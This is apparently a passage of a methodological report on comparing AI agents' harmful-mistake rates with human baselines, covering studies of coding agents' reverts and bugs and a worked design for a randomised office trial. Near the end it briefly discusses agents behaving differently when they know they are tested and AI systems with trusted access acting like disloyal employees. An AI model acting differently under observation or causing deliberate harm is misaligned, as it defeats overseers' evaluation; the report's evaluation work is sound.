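Rare mistakes make random replay impractical, since 2,000 ordinary tasks would produce only one or two wrong deletions by clerks. The office could instead concentrate on a known hazard and weight the results, as in importance sampling. Suppose 2% of tasks involve folders with almost identical names. The office replays 400 of them, and the clerks delete the wrong file in 12 and the agent in 8:

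clerks: 0.02 × 12/400 = 6 per 10,000 tasks

agent: 0.02 × 8/400 = 4 per 10,000 tasks

Because both sides did the same tasks, the office can set aside those in which both failed or both succeeded. If both failed in 3, the clerks alone failed in 9 and the agent alone in 5. If the two sides were equally likely to fail, the clerks would still have 9 or more of those 14 failures about one time in five, so 400 tasks aren't enough to show that the agent is better. With the same proportions, about 2,100 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the agent better. At 15 minutes each, that is about 525 hours of clerks' time. Detecting the same difference in ordinary work would take about 150,000 tasks on each side, but the reduction applies only to this hazard.

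### How replay and reality drift apart

Replay is most reliable for a single decision, because each new action makes the recording less relevant. If an agent emails a colleague a different question from the one the clerk asked, the recorded answer no longer fits. If each step has a 95% chance of leaving the recording usable, the chance that it is still usable after 50 steps is about 8% (0.95^50). Once it is unusable, evaluators have to simulate the colleague, as Nuro simulates other drivers, or ask a real colleague to play the part. OpenAI replays only one reply per conversation and found no meaningful improvement from simulating more. That may not hold for office tasks, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

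People also change their behaviour once a new system is in use. They may give a better agent harder tasks or stop checking its work, and fraudsters may write messages designed to fool it. Earlier recordings don't capture these changes. OpenAI's forecasts remained fairly accurate when users' requests changed, but the GPT-5 models replaced one another within months and did similar work. The researchers warn against applying the result to a model with very different abilities.

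A replay that starts from a recorded problem also can't measure whether a person or agent would have prevented it. A clerk who renames two confusingly similar folders in January may prevent a dozen wrong deletions by June, but a replay of the June tasks would still contain the old names.

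## How does agents' code compare with human code in the same projects?

People and agents already work side by side in public software projects, which keep detailed records, so researchers can compare how they handle the same work without staging a replay, as they would have to in an office. A contributor saves each change as a commit, then submits one or more commits for the project to accept in a pull request. The project's maintainers, often with the help of software, review the request and either merge it or turn it down. They can later revert a merged change, which means undoing it with a new commit. Researchers can therefore count how often projects revert changes made by agents and by people.

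### Five agents and 810 projects

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. The human requests came from 810 projects that also used agents, with a cap on the number per project. Kraishan followed each merged request for 90 days.

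| Author | Share of requests merged | Median lines changed | Share of merged requests reverted | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% | |
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
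| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |

Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, and Devin's was higher than the human rate. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate, but this is weak evidence for Claude Code, because only 267 of its merged requests were followed. An average over all five agents would mostly reflect Codex, which made three quarters of the merged agent requests.

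The agents' revert rates are based on 23,248 merged requests, but the 810 projects contain only 9,750 agent requests, merged or not. At least 58% of the merged agent requests must therefore have come from projects with no human requests in the sample, so the comparison is not limited to code in the same projects.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, show that comparing across projects can mislead. They studied 349,156 requests to change the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Projects merged 87.4% of the requests that agents wrote under a developer's name, compared with 78.9% of people's. But within the same project, the agents' requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, after adjusting for size and date. People tend to use these agents in projects that merge most requests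 anyway. Similarly, Codex's low revert rate could be partly due to its use in projects that seldom revert anything.

Kraishan also searched the added lines for security warning signs, such as a password written into the code. The search found at least one in 2.9% of agent requests and 4.6% of human ones (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.47 to 0.85). A match isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and the search misses flaws that depend on context. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical request was nearly ten times as long as the typical human one. Its figure also seems to include rejected requests, while almost all the human requests searched had passed review.

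### Why one study finds 11% and another 1%

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (which store a project's files and history) for traces of agents. For each of three agents, they compared the agent's commits with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
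|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.32 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 1.26 |

The bug-fix ratio is the share of the agent's commits whose messages mention fixing a bug, divided by the same share for people. In the Claude Code comparison, the shares are 55.4% for the agent and 41.8% for people. Khosravani and Mockus think a ratio above 1 shows that developers use these agents more for repairs. It doesn't mean that the agent's code has more bugs.

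The human revert rates here are around 1%, compared with Kraishan's 11.5%. Part of the gap arises because a pull request often contains two or more commits. But if each commit had a 1.6% chance of being reverted, a pull request with two commits would have only about a 3% chance.

Most of the rest probably comes from how Kraishan detected reverts. For each merged request, he took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file with a revert-like message. He describes no check that the commit undid the request in question. If 1 in 100 commits is a revert, a file that receives 12 more commits within 90 days has an 11% chance of getting at least one:

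1 − 0.99^12 = 0.114

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a check matters. It also used AIDev, and looked for requests that repaired an earlier one within 30 days. A fix to the same file followed 14.7% of merged human requests. After human annotators and a language model judged whether each fix repaired something the earlier request had introduced, the figure fell to 2.3%. If Kraishan's reverts shrank in the same proportion, the human rate would be about 1.8%, close to the census figure.

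Kraishan's 11.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often projects undo a given piece of human work. The comparison between agents and people is more robust, because unrelated reverts affect both groups and mostly pull the odds ratios towards 1. Unrelated reverts would make an agent look better if it worked on files that rarely change, but Codex's files received slightly more later commits than people's did.

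### Bugs and follow-up fixes

Maintainers don't revert every faulty change, so other researchers have tried to trace the bugs. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. They took equal numbers from each project and from each quarter of the period in which it used agents. They searched commit messages for keywords to find bug fixes, then used the SZZ algorithm to identify the earlier commits that introduced the bugs.

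Agents' requests were less likely to contain a bug-introducing commit in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 8% of the time. The algorithm used to identify these commits is also inaccurate. In an earlier evaluation of the version the study used, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. If it errs equally often for both groups, these errors hide real differences. The study found no evidence that agents introduce more bugs, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

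Barrak and colleagues matched requests more closely, pairing each agent request with the human one nearest in time from the same project. They checked 2,645 pairs for configurations that tend to waste computing resources or are hard to maintain. In 179 pairs, only the agent's request introduced such a problem, and in 176, only the human's did, for an odds ratio of 179/176, or 1.02 (interval 0.83 to 1.25).

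Takerngsaksiri and colleagues got a less favourable result for agents. Of 2,012 merged agent requests, 3.68% needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. To compare requests only within the same project, they used the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

OR = Σ (a × d / n) / Σ (b × c / n)

Each sum runs over the 218 projects that had both agent and human requests. For each project, *a* is the number of agent requests that needed a fix and *b* is the number that did not, *c* and *d* are the same counts for human requests, and *n* is the total number of requests. The result was 1.62 (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

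The way they searched for fixes may have exaggerated the gap, however. They looked for them among the requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of the human ones. People made 89% of the recorded fixes to human requests but 27% of those to agents' requests, so missing human fixes lower the human rate more. If the sample contains half of all human fixes, the true rates are roughly

agents: 3.68% × (0.73 + 0.27/0.5) = 4.7%

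people: 2.34% × (0.11 + 0.89/0.5) = 4.4%

and most of the difference disappears. Nobody has published the actual share, so 1.62 is weak evidence that agents' code needs more repairs.

A result from the census also depends on who fixes the bugs. Khosravani and Mockus calculated how often an agent had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it, relative to the agent's share of all commits. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The agents' code may look much less buggy than people's partly because the calculation leaves out bugs that agents fixed. If people make half as large a share of the fixes to agents' code as of the fixes to human code, agents' code would get a ratio of about 0.5 even if it were just as buggy. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence, because many later commits are missing from their data.

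### Tasks, review and size

People decide which tasks agents get, and it is unclear whether this favours the agents or the people in a comparison. According to Khosravani and Mockus, 43% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev added features, compared with 29% of people's. New features may be riskier than small repairs, which would count against the agents. But developers may give agents the well-defined tasks and keep the difficult ones. That could help explain why *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that might break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Standardisation can adjust for the type of task, but not for unrecorded differences in difficulty.

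Review makes merged code look better than what the author submitted, and it filters some agents' work heavily. Projects left 57% of Copilot's requests and 46% of Devin's unmerged, compared with 24% of people's. Devin has a higher revert rate than people among merged requests (14.5% against 11.5%), but a lower one among all submitted requests (0.538 × 14.5% = 7.8% against 0.764 × 11.5% = 8.8%). Someone relying on merged code needs the rate among merged requests, while the rate among all submitted requests gives an author credit for bad requests that reviewers caught. Strict selection can't explain Codex's result, though, since projects merged a larger share of its requests than of people's.

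Reviewers may also be less thorough with agents' work, which would raise the agents' revert rates. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviews within the same projects. A person took part in reviewing 42% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 47% of the reviewed human ones, and software alone reviewed the rest. Some people may have read a pull request without leaving a comment, so the true shares are probably higher.

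Longer requests have more places to go wrong, which puts agents that write long ones at a disadvantage. In the infrastructure data, the median request was 302 lines for agents working under a developer's name and 71 for people. In Kraishan's data, only Claude Code's requests were much longer than people's, but its revert rate was no higher. However, Kraishan checked only one file per request, so could have missed reverts in the other files of long requests.

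These data probably make agents look worse than they are now, because Kraishan studied agents from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The newer agents' revert rates may not have fallen as much as their abilities have improved, though, because people give better agents harder work.

### AI help hidden in the human group

Many pull requests that carry a person's name contain code written by an agent. Barrak and colleagues found traces of an agent in the commits of 12.3% of the requests labelled human, after removing those opened by automatic bots. The bots had opened a third of the requests labelled human, mostly to update software versions, and including them would have lowered the human merge rate from 79% to 69%.

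The real share is probably higher, because some agents leave hardly any traces. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits are marked as its own. Researchers may also miss traces that do exist. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot of their data, but only 3.3% came from its own account, so a researcher who searched only for that account would have counted the rest as human.

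Hidden AI work usually makes agents and people look more alike. If a share h of the human group is really AI work, H is the true human revert rate and A is the agents' rate, then

observed human rate = (1 − h) × H + h × A

If a share h of the requests counted as human were AI work with the same revert rate as the agent's, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − h. For example, if a tenth of the requests Kraishan counted as human were AI work with Codex's revert rate, the true human rate would be 12.1% instead of the observed 11.5%. If half were, it would be 16.9%.

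This assumes that hidden AI code is as good as openly labelled AI code, which is doubtful. In the infrastructure data, projects merged 86.6% of requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits and 70.3% of those Copilot opened itself. Developers may check code more carefully before submitting it under their own name, or they may use Copilot differently in the two cases.

Hidden AI work probably affects data from Kraishan's period much less than recent data. Agents opened fewer than 100 infrastructure requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, mostly under developers' names.

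### What is a revert evidence of?

A revert shows that someone no longer wanted a change, but often not why. The change may have contained a bug, or the project may have changed its plans. *ReDef* (2025), a dataset of faulty code changes, started with 6,257 reverted changes from 22 C and C++ projects and discarded about half, mostly because the revert didn't give a clear enough reason.

If changes of plan are equally common for agents and people, they make the two revert rates more similar. They may be more common for agents, because trying out an idea with an agent takes little effort and the developer can throw the result away. This would make agents' code look worse than it is. Khosravani and Mockus suggest a similar explanation for OpenHands, which people often use in new projects with many experimental commits.

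Counting reverts also misses many faults, because security holes can go unnoticed and maintainers often repair a fault instead of undoing the whole change. A project with good monitoring may revert more changes and suffer fewer failures. None of these studies tested whether reverts meet the conditions for a surrogate of serious harm, or linked them to outages or security breaches.

### Newer data from inside companies

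*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison from a company's live software. It analysed 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026 and examined the C++ changes in detail. Google's tools record whether a person or an AI system is writing the code as it is written, which should greatly reduce the amount of AI work counted as human. The AI group includes autocompleted code as well as code written by agents.

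Google reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. Before release, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often, and automatic checks for errors such as misuse of memory flagged them about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the change. These ratios are per change, and the median AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long (89 lines compared with 33), so the AI-generated code may have drawn fewer objections per line. The difference in length also makes the lower revert rate more impressive.

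Some problems appeared only after release. Over the year, the processor use of functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that of functions written mostly by people, and their memory use grew about 8% more. Counting reverts would not reveal this, since a slow function still works. Tran and colleagues conclude that tests and reviewers catch most serious faults, and that the main drawbacks of AI-generated code are extra review, maintenance and computing. That is plausible, but they don't report rates of outages or security breaches, which would test it most directly.

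Such a test is possible because at least one large technology company already traces outages to the changes that caused them, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). Its engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. A company that also recorded whether a person or an AI wrote each change could compare outage rates directly. If 1 in 10,000 human changes and 1 in 20,000 AI-generated changes caused an outage, the test would need about 360,000 changes of each kind, based on the earlier sample-size calculation. At 20,000 changes a day, split evenly between the two, collecting them would take about five weeks.

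## How would one build a human baseline for an office agent?

Software projects record nearly every change and who submitted it, but few offices keep such complete records. An office that wants a human baseline therefore has to plan it before an agent takes over the work. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent that handles access requests, files and customer messages causes more harm than its staff do. The figures in this example are illustrative.

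### The claim and the events

To decide whether to hand over the work, the company should ask whether the agent causes fewer harmful mistakes per 10,000 of this office's requests than the staff who handle them now. Asking only whether the agent is safer than people is too vague to test, because it leaves open which people, which harms and which work. "The agent" means one model version with fixed permissions and a fixed amount of human checking.

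The company then defines levels of severity by what its records can show for both sides.

| | Level 1: near miss | Level 2: repairable harm | Level 3: lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | The wrong person gets access but loses it within ten minutes | The wrong person still has access at the end of the day | That person opens confidential records |
| Files | Someone deletes the wrong file and restores it within ten minutes | The file is still missing at the end of the day, but a backup exists | No copy exists |
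| Customer messages | An automatic check holds a wrong message, and the sender corrects it | A customer receives wrong information and later a correction | A customer loses money, or an outsider receives confidential data |

The list also has to include harm from doing too little, since an agent that refused every access request would never let the wrong person in. The company therefore rates a wrongful refusal, or a request still unanswered after two days, as level 2. It should also look for mistakes that staff rarely make. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test in a simulated workplace where agents had to find their own tasks, the agents raised 2,304 items that were already closed and treated 43% of them as still open. In a real office, an agent that made this mistake could refund a customer twice.

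### Exposure, people and period

The exposure unit is one incoming request, so neither side can increase its exposure by splitting the work into steps. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites the actuarial criteria that such a unit should be proportional to expected loss, easy to obtain and verify, and consistent with past practice. The number of requests is not proportional to expected loss, because giving someone access to the payroll carries more risk than renaming a file. The company therefore calculates separate rates for access requests, files and messages, then combines them, weighted by the office's normal mix of requests.

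The human group is everyone who now handles the requests, including new and tired employees, because the agent would replace them all. The company also has to record who uses AI tools, because a baseline drawn from assisted work partly measures another AI system. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares 54 people with eleven agents on simulated workdays, but the people had an AI assistant on 126 of their 186 workdays. Across a slightly different set of 173 assisted workdays, the assistant did most or all of the work on 96.

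For 26 weeks, the ticket software randomly assigns each request to the agent or the staff. Road researchers can't assign trips to drivers this way, so they have to reweight their data to account for differences in place and time of day. Random assignment tends to balance such differences, including those nobody recorded.

Hospitals have run large randomised trials on ordinary work. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covered 12.1 million orders by 3,356 clinicians. Some clinicians could open only one patient's record at a time, and others could open up to four. Experts had recommended the limit of one, but it did not reduce orders for the wrong patient.

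The company compares the staff's error rate during the trial with their rate over the previous year. If they make far fewer mistakes in the trial, the lighter load or the extra attention has probably changed how they work.

### Finding the events

To measure near misses, the company can adapt a method that Spector and colleagues use. Their software searches hospital logs for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for another patient within the next ten minutes. The office equivalent might be an employee granting access to one colleague, withdrawing it, and granting it to another.

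To find out whether such patterns reflect real errors, interviewers phone the clinician within six hours and ask open questions. Two reviewers then judge the answers independently. In a preliminary analysis of orders flagged for the wrong frequency, such as twice a day instead of once, they confirmed 130 of 151 (86%) as errors.

Reviewers would have to judge the agent's near misses from its log. The agent may also do in ten minutes what takes a clerk a day, so the same time window covers very different amounts of work. The company should therefore use near misses to find causes and leave them out of the main comparison.

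For levels 2 and 3, software flags suspicious requests on both sides. Reviewers who don't know who did the work read every flagged request, plus 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests from each side. They also note the cause, such as a customer who gave the wrong address. Complaints count if they arrive within 90 days.

### Sample size and analysis plan

The company assumes that its staff make 20 harmful mistakes (level 2 or 3) per 10,000 requests, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the agent's rate is half that. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, it needs about 18,000 requests each for the staff and the agent. At 1,500 requests a week, the trial gives each side 19,500. The staff would make about 39 harmful mistakes in that time, and the agent would pass with 24 or fewer.

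Lasting harm is too rare for this comparison. If it occurs once in 10,000 requests, the human and agent samples would each contain about two cases. Even if the agent's sample contained none, we could conclude only that its rate is probably below 1.5 per 10,000.

Before the trial, the company writes down its question, data sources, adjustments, outcomes and sample-size calculation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend publishing these elements for driverless cars before the cars have covered many miles, so that outside experts can object in time. The company also specifies in its plan how analysts will treat several mistakes with one cause, and who can stop the trial if a customer suffers lasting harm.

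### Which human records already exist?

The sample size depends heavily on the assumed rate of harmful human mistakes. If the staff made 5 harmful mistakes per 10,000 requests instead of 20, the company would need about 72,000 requests on each side. Existing records can help the company choose a realistic rate, but they all have gaps.

| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket histories | Requests, response times and reopened cases | Mistakes that the requester never noticed |
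| Audit logs | Who opened, changed or deleted what | What the person meant to do |
| Failed software changes | Reverts, and outages that engineers traced to a change | Faults that nobody traced, and all other office work |
| Reports of misdirected emails | Cases that organisations noticed and reported | The number of emails sent |
| Phishing tests | Clicks per simulated fraudulent email | How often real ones arrive |
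| Fraud surveys | Frauds that organisations discovered and admit to | Undiscovered fraud, and the number of opportunities |

Hospital orders provide the most useful published rate. In 2018, clinicians in the health system that Spector and colleagues studied placed 21,401,986 electronic orders. Of these, 11,537 matched the wrong-patient pattern in the log, with a cancellation within 30 minutes, a rate of 5.4 per 10,000. This rate comes from ordinary work, so an office could use it as a rough guide to how often people pick the wrong name and correct themselves.

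It excludes the mistakes that clinicians didn't catch. Spector and colleagues argue that near misses have the same causes as errors that reach patients and are up to 100 times as common. But according to earlier interviews, interruptions caused 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, and an interrupted clinician may also be less likely to notice the mistake. The ratio of near misses to harm could therefore vary with the cause.

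Britain's benefits system has an error rate based on the value of incorrect payments. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background information and methodology note*, staff review a representative sample of claims and classify each incorrect payment by cause. One cause is official error, meaning a mistake or delay by the department, a local authority or the tax office. The department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts underpayments from official error at £1.2 billion in 2025–26, or 0.4% of spending. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives a further £1.1 billion of overpayments.

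The sampling method is a good model for an office, but the rate is measured per pound paid, not per decision. If all claims were equal in size, underpayments of 0.4% could mean that 1 claim in 100 is 40% too low or that 40 in 100 are 1% too low. An office therefore can't use the figure as a rate of mistakes per request.

Phishing tests have a clear denominator, but their results are stress-test rates. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails sent to employees at six hospitals and reports a median click rate of 16.7%. The rate depends on the type of email used, and Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, found that staff were much more likely to act on a customised email than on a general one. The company could still send the same test emails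 to its staff and its agent.

Regulators' breach counts usually lack a denominator. *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA), lists 61 reported breaches, most commonly misdirected emails, but not how many emails organisations sent. ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* states that organisations must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so the count omits breaches that nobody notices.

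*CoworkerBench* compares people and office agents directly, but on set tasks with a faster clock. People passed 69% of the technical checks and the agents averaged 95%, but on discretion and fairness the two were nearly level, at 56% and 57%. These pass rates don't measure how often harm occurs, but they suggest that the company should look closely at access requests and confidential messages, where discretion matters.

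### Checking the design against two frameworks

In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) give 15 recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars' crash records with a human baseline. The group includes employees of Waymo and Cruise and researchers from IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities.

| Recommendation | Does the office design meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Align events and exposure | Mostly: assignment is random and definitions are the same, but logs may capture more of the agent's mistakes |
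| 2. Be accurate, but conservative when in doubt | Yes, if analysts count unclear cases against the agent but not against the staff |
| 3. Favour directly measurable outcomes | Partly: reviewers have to judge whether a message was wrong |
| 4. Justify any transformation of the data | Yes: the only one is the weighting of reviewed requests |
| 5. Quantify uncertainty | Partly: the review sample is too small to rule out many missed mistakes |
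| 6–10. Describe the data, both groups, the deployment, the methods and the limitations | Yes, if the company publishes them |
| 11. Build on earlier research | Barely: there are few office baselines to build on |
| 12–13. Ask a specific question and keep the conclusions within its scope | Yes, if the company makes no claims about other offices |
| 14. Take care when relating minor to severe harm | Yes: the company draws no conclusion about level 3 from level 2 |
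| 15. Report events per unit of exposure | Yes |

The fifth recommendation has a serious problem. Even if reviewers find no mistakes in 3,000 unflagged requests from one side, the software could still have missed up to 10 per 10,000, half the rate the company expects for its staff. If it misses equally many on both sides, a better agent will still seem better, but the measured ratio between the two error rates will be wrong. Reviewers could read more of the requests that the software scored as nearly suspicious.

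The second recommendation, counting unclear cases against the agent, protects customers from a bad agent but may delay a good one. The company should weigh this tradeoff, and publishing a neutral estimate alongside the conservative one would show how much the choice matters.

The checklist seems too lenient for offices on the first recommendation. It requires researchers to address differences in how each side records events, but only advises them to address differences in exposure. In an office that doesn't assign tasks randomly, giving the agent the easy ones could reverse the result.

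The last recommendation concerns figures such as Tesla's miles per collision, where equal gains in miles don't reduce crashes equally. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to hold before operational data can support a comparison. It has five requirements:

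- **Construct:** the measured events must represent what the claim is about. The design meets this only partly, because it counts a late reply and a misdirected invoice as equal.
- **Exposure:** the denominator must reflect the opportunity for an event. Requests do so within each type of work.
- **Domain:** the claim must state where it applies, which here is one office with one mix of requests.
- **Capture:** evaluators must document how events enter the data. The company can do this, but documentation won't recover mistakes that left no trace.
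- **Governance:** evaluators must specify who has access to the data, who chose the comparison group and how independent the analysis is. The design fails this requirement as it stands, because the company controls everything.

The contract is a concept rather than a tested protocol, and how well it transfers beyond driving is uncertain. Its advice to plan measurements before deployment is immediately useful, because a company that starts logging requests only when the agent arrives can't reconstruct the previous year's human rate.

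### Who may see the logs?

The company holds the tickets and staff logs, and the agent's developer may hold the records of what the model did. Both have an interest in the result, but excluding them would leave an outside analyst without data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a partnership between US carmakers and the government that addresses a similar problem. Manufacturers with nearly 70% of the US market pool their data through MITRE, a third party that protects trade secrets and manufacturers' identities. Companies could pool their request logs in the same way, which would also help them study lasting harm.

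Employees face more risk, because managers could use the logs to discipline or replace them. An employee may not feel free to refuse when a manager asks for consent, and if some do refuse, the remaining sample may be unrepresentative.

The company can reduce the intrusion by collecting less. *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* used the sender, recipient, time and length of each message, and the researchers retrieved no message content. An office could use similar metadata to find messages that someone recalled and then sent to another address, but not to find a wrong price in the text, so reviewers would still have to read a sample of messages.

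Spector and colleagues' interviewers ask for verbal consent and wait three months after an interview or a refusal before contacting the same clinician again. The company could also promise not to use the data against individuals, as airlines do in cockpit audits. Staff would have more reason to believe that promise if someone outside the company held the names.

Other industries' experience with incident reports supports that separation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found that few reporting schemes serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a penalty are less likely to report. The US aviation regulator therefore has NASA run its voluntary scheme. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity.

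Wei and Heim also stress collecting reports from everyone who might see harm. For pesticides, that includes farm workers, doctors and poison control centres. In an office, it would include customers and the technicians who restore lost files. Public databases of AI incidents lack industry support and often omit the details needed to learn from a case.

Voluntary reports can reveal kinds of harm that the company forgot to list, but they can't provide the human baseline, because the number of reports rises both when people make more mistakes and when they trust the scheme more. The company needs its random sample to tell which has happened.

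### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues list nearly 20 studies that compare driverless cars with a baseline, and all of them measure exposure by distance. Office work has no equivalent unit for comparing an access request with a customer message, or one company's requests with another's. A company can avoid adding up unlike things by reporting a separate rate for each type of request. To get a single total, it would have to decide how many misdirected messages are as bad as one lost file, and no statistical method can settle that.

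**Some harms appear late or are never discovered.** People usually notice a crash at once, but an employee who wrongly has access to the payroll may misuse it a year later or never. The company can count each case of wrong access, whether or not anyone misuses it, and follow employees and agents for the same period, much as insurance studies allow time for claims to arrive. No known method adjusts for leaks that nobody discovers.

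Staff usually change one at a time, while a model update can replace every copy of the agent at once. Driverless cars have this problem too, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues suggest analysing each version separately or using a rolling window of recent driving. In the example, a version that lasts six weeks would handle 4,500 requests and make only four or five harmful mistakes at a rate of 10 per 10,000. A rolling window contains more requests but mixes versions.

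The company can keep the agent's version fixed during the trial. Afterwards, it can start each new version on a small share of requests and test it on a fixed set of recorded situations, but it still won't have a precise rate for the newest version. It also has to decide whether a new prompt or tool counts as a new version.

**Shared errors.** Suppose 1,000 clerks in different offices each independently make a certain mistake on one day in 1,000. On average, one office has the problem each day. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent, one in each office, share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000. Every office then has the problem on the same day. The average rate is the same, but so many errors at once could overwhelm the people who repair the damage.

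A 26-week trial would have an 83% chance of missing that day. With millions of copies, the damage could be far larger. The company can report the largest cluster next to the average rate and limit how much work the agent completes before someone checks it. These steps limit the damage, but the company still won't know how often a shared fault will occur.

Both the agent and the staff may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Live requests avoid artificial scenarios that the agent could recognise, but it might still read about the trial in the company's files. The company can keep the plan where the agent cannot read it and continue random checks after the trial. For staff, comparing the trial with last year's records gives some idea of how much observation changes their behaviour. No known method can establish how an agent would behave if it were certain that nobody was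 checking.

An agent might cause harms that no employee could, such as sending 40,000 wrong messages in an hour. The staff's rate for this is zero because they can't work that fast, however careless they are. Deliberate harm is also hard to compare between agents and staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) likens AI systems with trusted access to employees who might betray their employer, but notes that many measures against disloyal employees have little empirical basis. For harms like these, a human baseline can't show whether a limit is strict enough, so the company has to set an absolute limit and enforce it through permissions, for example by blocking the agent once it has sent 100 messages in an hour.
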